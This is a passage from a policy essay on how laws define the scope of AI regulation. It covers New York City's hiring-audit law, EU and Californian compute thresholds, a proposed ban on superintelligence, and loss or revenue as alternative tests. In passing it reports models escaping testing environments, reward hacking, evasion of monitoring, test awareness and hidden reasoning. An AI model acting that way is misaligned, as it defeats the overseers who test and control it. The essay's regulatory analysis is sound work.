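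The sample was mostly firms that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. The study also came early, when auditors were scarce. A year later, the number of published audits was still small for a city with so many employers. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every public audit and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, as of early November 2024.

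The published audits may also be more favourable than the unpublished ones. They contained 386 impact ratios, which divide one group's selection or scoring rate by that of the most favoured group. Only nine were below 0.8, the usual warning level in American discrimination cases. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market have ratios below that level, and that some clients had paid for audits and kept them private. Publishing a bad result can invite a lawsuit, so employers have a reason to interpret the scope narrowly.

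In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The staff also placed test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Their firm advises employers on such audits.

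Those 32 companies had all published audits, so the 17 problems are evidence of weak enforcement against such employers, but little evidence about employers that decided they were out of scope. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Applicants rarely know whether a tool is covered, so complaints are a poor way to find employers that did not publish audits.

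Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a larger budget, a new data analysis division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. More investigators could ask employers how they weigh a score, but employers could still change that weight from one vacancy to the next.

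New York's experience is not a good argument against defining scope by use, because nobody had trouble deciding what counts as hiring. The trouble came from the third element, the tool's influence on the decision. Schuett's definition of automated decision-making would have a worse version of this problem, because it excludes any system that leaves the decision to a person. An employer could avoid regulation by having a manager approve every ranking.

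Connecticut has chosen a broader test, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). From October 2027, its law will cover any technology that processes personal data by computation if the output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. The law does not specify a technique, and a score with 30% of the weight would probably qualify. "Substantial" is vaguer than New York's comparison of weights, but harder for employers to avoid by adjusting a percentage. Connecticut also requires less of employers, who must give notices but need not commission audits.

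### Regulating the conduct and ignoring the technology

Some critics would drop the technical elements altogether. Paul Waller, a visiting fellow at the University of Bradford, argues that regulators should focus on the point where one person's action may harm another. He compares AI to physics, where lawmakers had no reason to react to E = mc² until people could use the energy from nuclear fission. In his view, lawmakers should start from a field such as medical diagnosis or policing and ask what harm new methods could do there, whatever they are called.

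Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, warn that lawmakers have already written definitions that accidentally cover things they were not meant to cover. Schuett supports his own approach by quoting their remark that the law needs rules against unsafe driving rather than rules that decide whether a car is a robot. The remark goes further than his approach, because a rule against unsafe driving also applies to human drivers and so needs no list of techniques or capabilities.

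This solves the credit-score problem. A law that forbids lenders to discriminate applies whether a committee or a training program chose the weights. Connecticut's law takes a step in this direction, since an employer accused of discrimination cannot defend itself by saying it used an automated tool. New York City also seems to be moving this way. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws.

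Rules about conduct can also be vague. A bill before New York's City Council would let Levine's department move faster against "unconscionable" practices, which include taking unfair advantage of a consumer's lack of knowledge, according to WilmerHale. The bill doesn't depend on a definition of AI, but companies would have to guess what counts as unfair.

More seriously, a ban on harmful conduct helps only if somebody can detect the harm. Discrimination in hiring was illegal long before Local Law 144, but the city added audits because a rejected applicant cannot compare the rejection rates for men and women. A law that requires testing before a tool is used must specify which tools it covers, which brings back the problem of scope. Conduct rules can therefore replace a definition of AI where the law punishes harm, but not where it requires precautions.

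### Covering all digital technology, or leaving the line to regulators

Dufour and colleagues accept the need for precautions and would remove the boundary between AI and other software. In Oxford Law Blogs, they proposed renaming the EU's draft the "Technology Regulation", applying it to all current and future digital technology, and keeping its risk levels. The same duties would then apply to both credit scores, and none would apply to a spreadsheet for planning holidays, because its use is not risky.

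This proposal is close to what Schuett thought the draft already did, and it would formalize what he called an "empty shell". It would burden simple software in listed uses. A lender with three hand-picked weights might have to keep the same records as one with a neural network, unless the duties vary with the technique, as those in Article 10 do. The proposal's supporters point out that EU countries can make their own rules only outside the regulation's scope, but they do not discuss the constitutional drawback of extending that scope to all digital technology, which would leave national parliaments less room to legislate.

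In its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the British government instead described AI by two broad characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, and declined to give it a fixed legal definition. Existing regulators were to apply common principles in their own fields, where they could develop more detailed definitions. A financial regulator could thus decide that a simple credit score deserved attention, while a medical regulator used a different definition for diagnostic software.

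Casey and Lemley offer some support for this division of labour. They prefer case-by-case judgements by courts, but say that if the law must have definitions, regulators should write them and they should be short-lived. Waller adds that regulators of medicines and medical devices are used to adapting to new technology. But a firm selling one product to banks and hospitals may have to satisfy two definitions, and a use that no regulator supervises may fall under none.

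The approach also depends on how much each regulator knows. New York's department admitted that it had little technical expertise, and it had arranged for the city's technology office to help. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, the Comptroller found that the department did not consistently use that help when deciding whether a hiring tool fell under the law.

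## Setting the scope of rules for the most advanced models

Leaving definitions to the regulator of each field works badly for a model that people can put to almost any use. The same language model can mark essays, write malware and plan a chemistry experiment, and its developer cannot know in advance how customers will use it. Some risks also arise before the model has any customers. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A law that applies only once a hospital or an employer adopts a system would not cover such incidents.

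Schuett discusses this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people in a wide range of cognitive tasks. He considers three causes of risk as a basis for the definition: technique, application and capability. He thinks technique is unreliable because researchers disagree about whether today's methods can produce AGI. Applications are a poor basis because AGI is general-purpose, although a law could still treat systems that answer questions differently from systems that carry out commands. The capability that makes AGI dangerous is general intelligence itself, and he doubts that anyone can define it precisely enough for a statute.

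He therefore suggests defining capabilities that could lead to AGI. His example is recursive self-improvement, "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". This wording is too broad, since a chess program that gets better by playing against itself would qualify. In November 2026, California's government recommended that the state have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, which it describes as a model designing its own successor "without human input". This definition excludes the chess program, but a company could avoid it by having an engineer approve each new design. Real cases lie between a tool that helps engineers write code and a model that designs its successor alone, and lawmakers have to pick a point between the two.

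### Counting computation

Legislators have mostly avoided this problem by combining a loose description of generality with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which it describes as showing "significant generality" and performing a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the rules even if its training took 10^24 operations.

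Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties, such as testing for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents, apply to models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider can try to rebut this presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

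California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations. Mayer Brown (2025) describes foundation models as trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

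New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for such models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after lawmakers agreed to amend it to resemble California's law, with a revenue test of $500 million. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

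Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate the compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of words it trains on. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those count. For a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives these results:

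| Parameters | Training compute | Lines crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9 × 10^22 | None |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | EU, general-purpose |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | EU, general-purpose and systemic risk |
| 1.2 trillion | 1.08 × 10^26 | Both EU lines, California and New York |

The formula covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. According to the California Department of Technology, SB 53 also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model uses twice as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the total rises to 1.08 × 10^26, and the model becomes a frontier model in California even though its size hasn't changed.

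### How a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated the gain at roughly sixfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes between 15 and 16 months. A capability that needed 10^26 operations at the start of 2026 would need fewer than 10^25 by May 2027, and a model with that capability would fall below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

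Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his article, adds that some of these models advanced the frontier. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

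Some models may be exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's largest models may well have exceeded SB 53's compute threshold. One such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer under the law. But the law requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so Anthropic would not have to publish one for a model below the threshold, however capable.

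A fixed threshold can also become too broad. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that cheaper computing and continued investment could push many more models over the threshold. A threshold can be too broad and too narrow at the same time if a company with old methods and a large budget crosses it with a mediocre model while a more skilful competitor stays below it with a better one.

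### Why lawmakers still use compute, and how they can update it

Compute is a number that a developer can plan before training starts, while tests of a finished model can only be run afterwards. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to consider these advantages when it reviews the law's definitions, and to favour definitions that a developer can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify.

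Compute is hard to estimate from public information. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that people had often overestimated the compute behind its models. If specialists outside the company got this wrong, a regulator that relies on public information would too. The law can solve this by requiring developers to disclose the figure, but the requirement has to cover developers who say they are below the compute threshold.

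The EU can update its threshold fairly quickly because the AI Act lets the Commission change it by delegated act, without a new statute. California's lawmakers removed a similar power from SB 53. An earlier version let the Attorney General adjust which developers the bill covered, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law instead requires the Department of Technology to send recommendations to the legislature every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The department accepted public comments only until 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan published his figures.

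Whoever updates the threshold must also decide whether to raise or lower it. If a law is meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger, the threshold should fall as methods improve. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a reduction to 10^25. If the law is meant to cover only the leading developers, the threshold may have to rise as everyone uses more compute. SB 53 calls for definitions that apply to models "at the frontier", which suggests that it is meant to cover only the leading developers, but its focus on catastrophic risk suggests that it is meant to cover every sufficiently dangerous model.

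A schedule could lower the threshold automatically. Dividing 10^26 by six each year would give about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years, below the compute of the 70-billion-parameter model in the table. The lower threshold would burden developers who had not learned the newer methods and whose models were still weak. The EU's power to designate individual models avoids this problem, though the Commission first has to notice the model.

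### Does "artificial superintelligence" already exist?

Lawmakers could instead define the capability they fear. The bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled in September 2026 would ban artificial superintelligence, a term nearly the same as the one Executive Order 14434 uses for all AI. The bill's first test is whether a system can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. The test also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

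Whether current models meet this test depends on which humans the bill refers to. Chatbots already write software, translate, summarise research and answer medical questions better than most adults. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a recent model has begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The best public models already qualify if the standard is an ordinary person and a few dozen kinds of written work count as a broad range, but not if the standard is a leading expert in every field.

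The first reading fits the words better, because the summary mentions neither experts nor every field. But the bill's sponsors seem to want the second. A statement from Sanders's office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence", a higher bar than matching it. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Companies must be able to tell whether their existing products would be illegal, since the bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty".

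The second test covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It is more directly tied to the harm, and a chatbot would not meet it just by translating well. But nobody can safely test the whole capability, so a regulator would have to infer it from smaller experiments, such as checking whether a model can copy itself to another computer or evade monitoring. Competent evaluators could draw different conclusions from the same results.

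The bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", much as Schuett advised. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives three examples: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Help with weapons is the most workable criterion, because evaluators can compare how far people get with and without the model. Deception and self-modification need much narrower wording, because a poker program deceives its opponents when it bluffs and a spam filter that keeps learning modifies how it works.

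### Perplexity as a measure of capability

OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a measure closer to capability than compute is. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that developers should use it to compare models. If a model gives the actual next token a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in another, the geometric mean is one quarter and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

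Pachocki wants laboratories to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have since called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step. Both proposals are for commitments by companies, but a legislature could write the same measure into a scope clause.

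Loss has advantages over compute. It reflects improvements in method, which a count of operations does not. Ordinary benchmarks stop being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly, while loss can keep falling. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it may indicate abilities that nobody has tested yet. OpenAI reports that its loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, and it expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

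Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit. He objects first that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. 机器之心 gives the figures he uses for four older OpenAI models. The last column shows Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, where higher scores are better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
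|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5. This mismatch between loss and capability is a serious defect in any law that relies on loss alone, but it counts less against Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements.

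Kaplan also argues that developers could easily manipulate the measure. A developer can make its model's loss look worse, without weakening the finished product, by changing how training ends or adding a second training objective. Customers do not choose models for their low loss, so the company loses almost nothing by doing this. To lower its score on an index of useful abilities, the company would have to sell a worse model or lie about it. Kaplan wants independent evaluators working inside the companies because developers might still be tempted to lie if a high score triggered expensive duties.

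His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can lead to reward hacking. In the company's automated audits, misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained model grew stronger, from a score of 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. This objection is still the least certain of the three. The audit results cover only four models from one company, and Kaplan concedes that the best of them was also the most aware that it was being tested. He also accepts that stronger pretraining may let models reason more without writing it down, so monitors could not read it.

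Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that they vary with the training data and with how a model divides text into tokens. Anthropic's first Claude model, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's scale, far below the 0.76 of OpenAI's recent model on OpenAI's scale. A statute that said only "a loss below 0.7" would cover the obsolete model and miss the new one. The statute would also have to specify the test text and the unit, and require that the text be kept secret so that developers could not train on it.

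### Regulating developers by size or spending

A law can also define its scope by developer, as SB 53 partly does with its revenue test. Legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the copy of the Assembly's analysis at California Compute (2025). Revenue is easy to audit, and counting affiliates' revenue stops a company from avoiding the law by moving its research into a subsidiary.

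But a developer's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product could train a frontier model without counting as a large frontier developer. It would still have to publish transparency reports, but not the yearly safety framework that the law requires of developers above the revenue threshold, as Secure Privacy explains.

Spending on AI research and computing would be a better test. It would include the experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning that Kaplan considers important, so a developer could not avoid the rules by keeping each training run small. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which can be stronger than anything on sale. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on its capability index, compared with 179.4 for its best public model. Accountants would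 need rules for dividing costs between AI and other work, especially at companies that also sell cloud computing.

A spending test would still miss a small group that builds something dangerous cheaply. If computing prices stay constant and efficiency improves sixfold each year, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost under $3 million in two years. Lawmakers worried about such groups also need a capability test, such as one for whether a model can help with biological weapons. California's November recommendations go further, proposing baseline standards for AI companies of every size. Those standards would need no revenue threshold, but the state would have to define "AI company."
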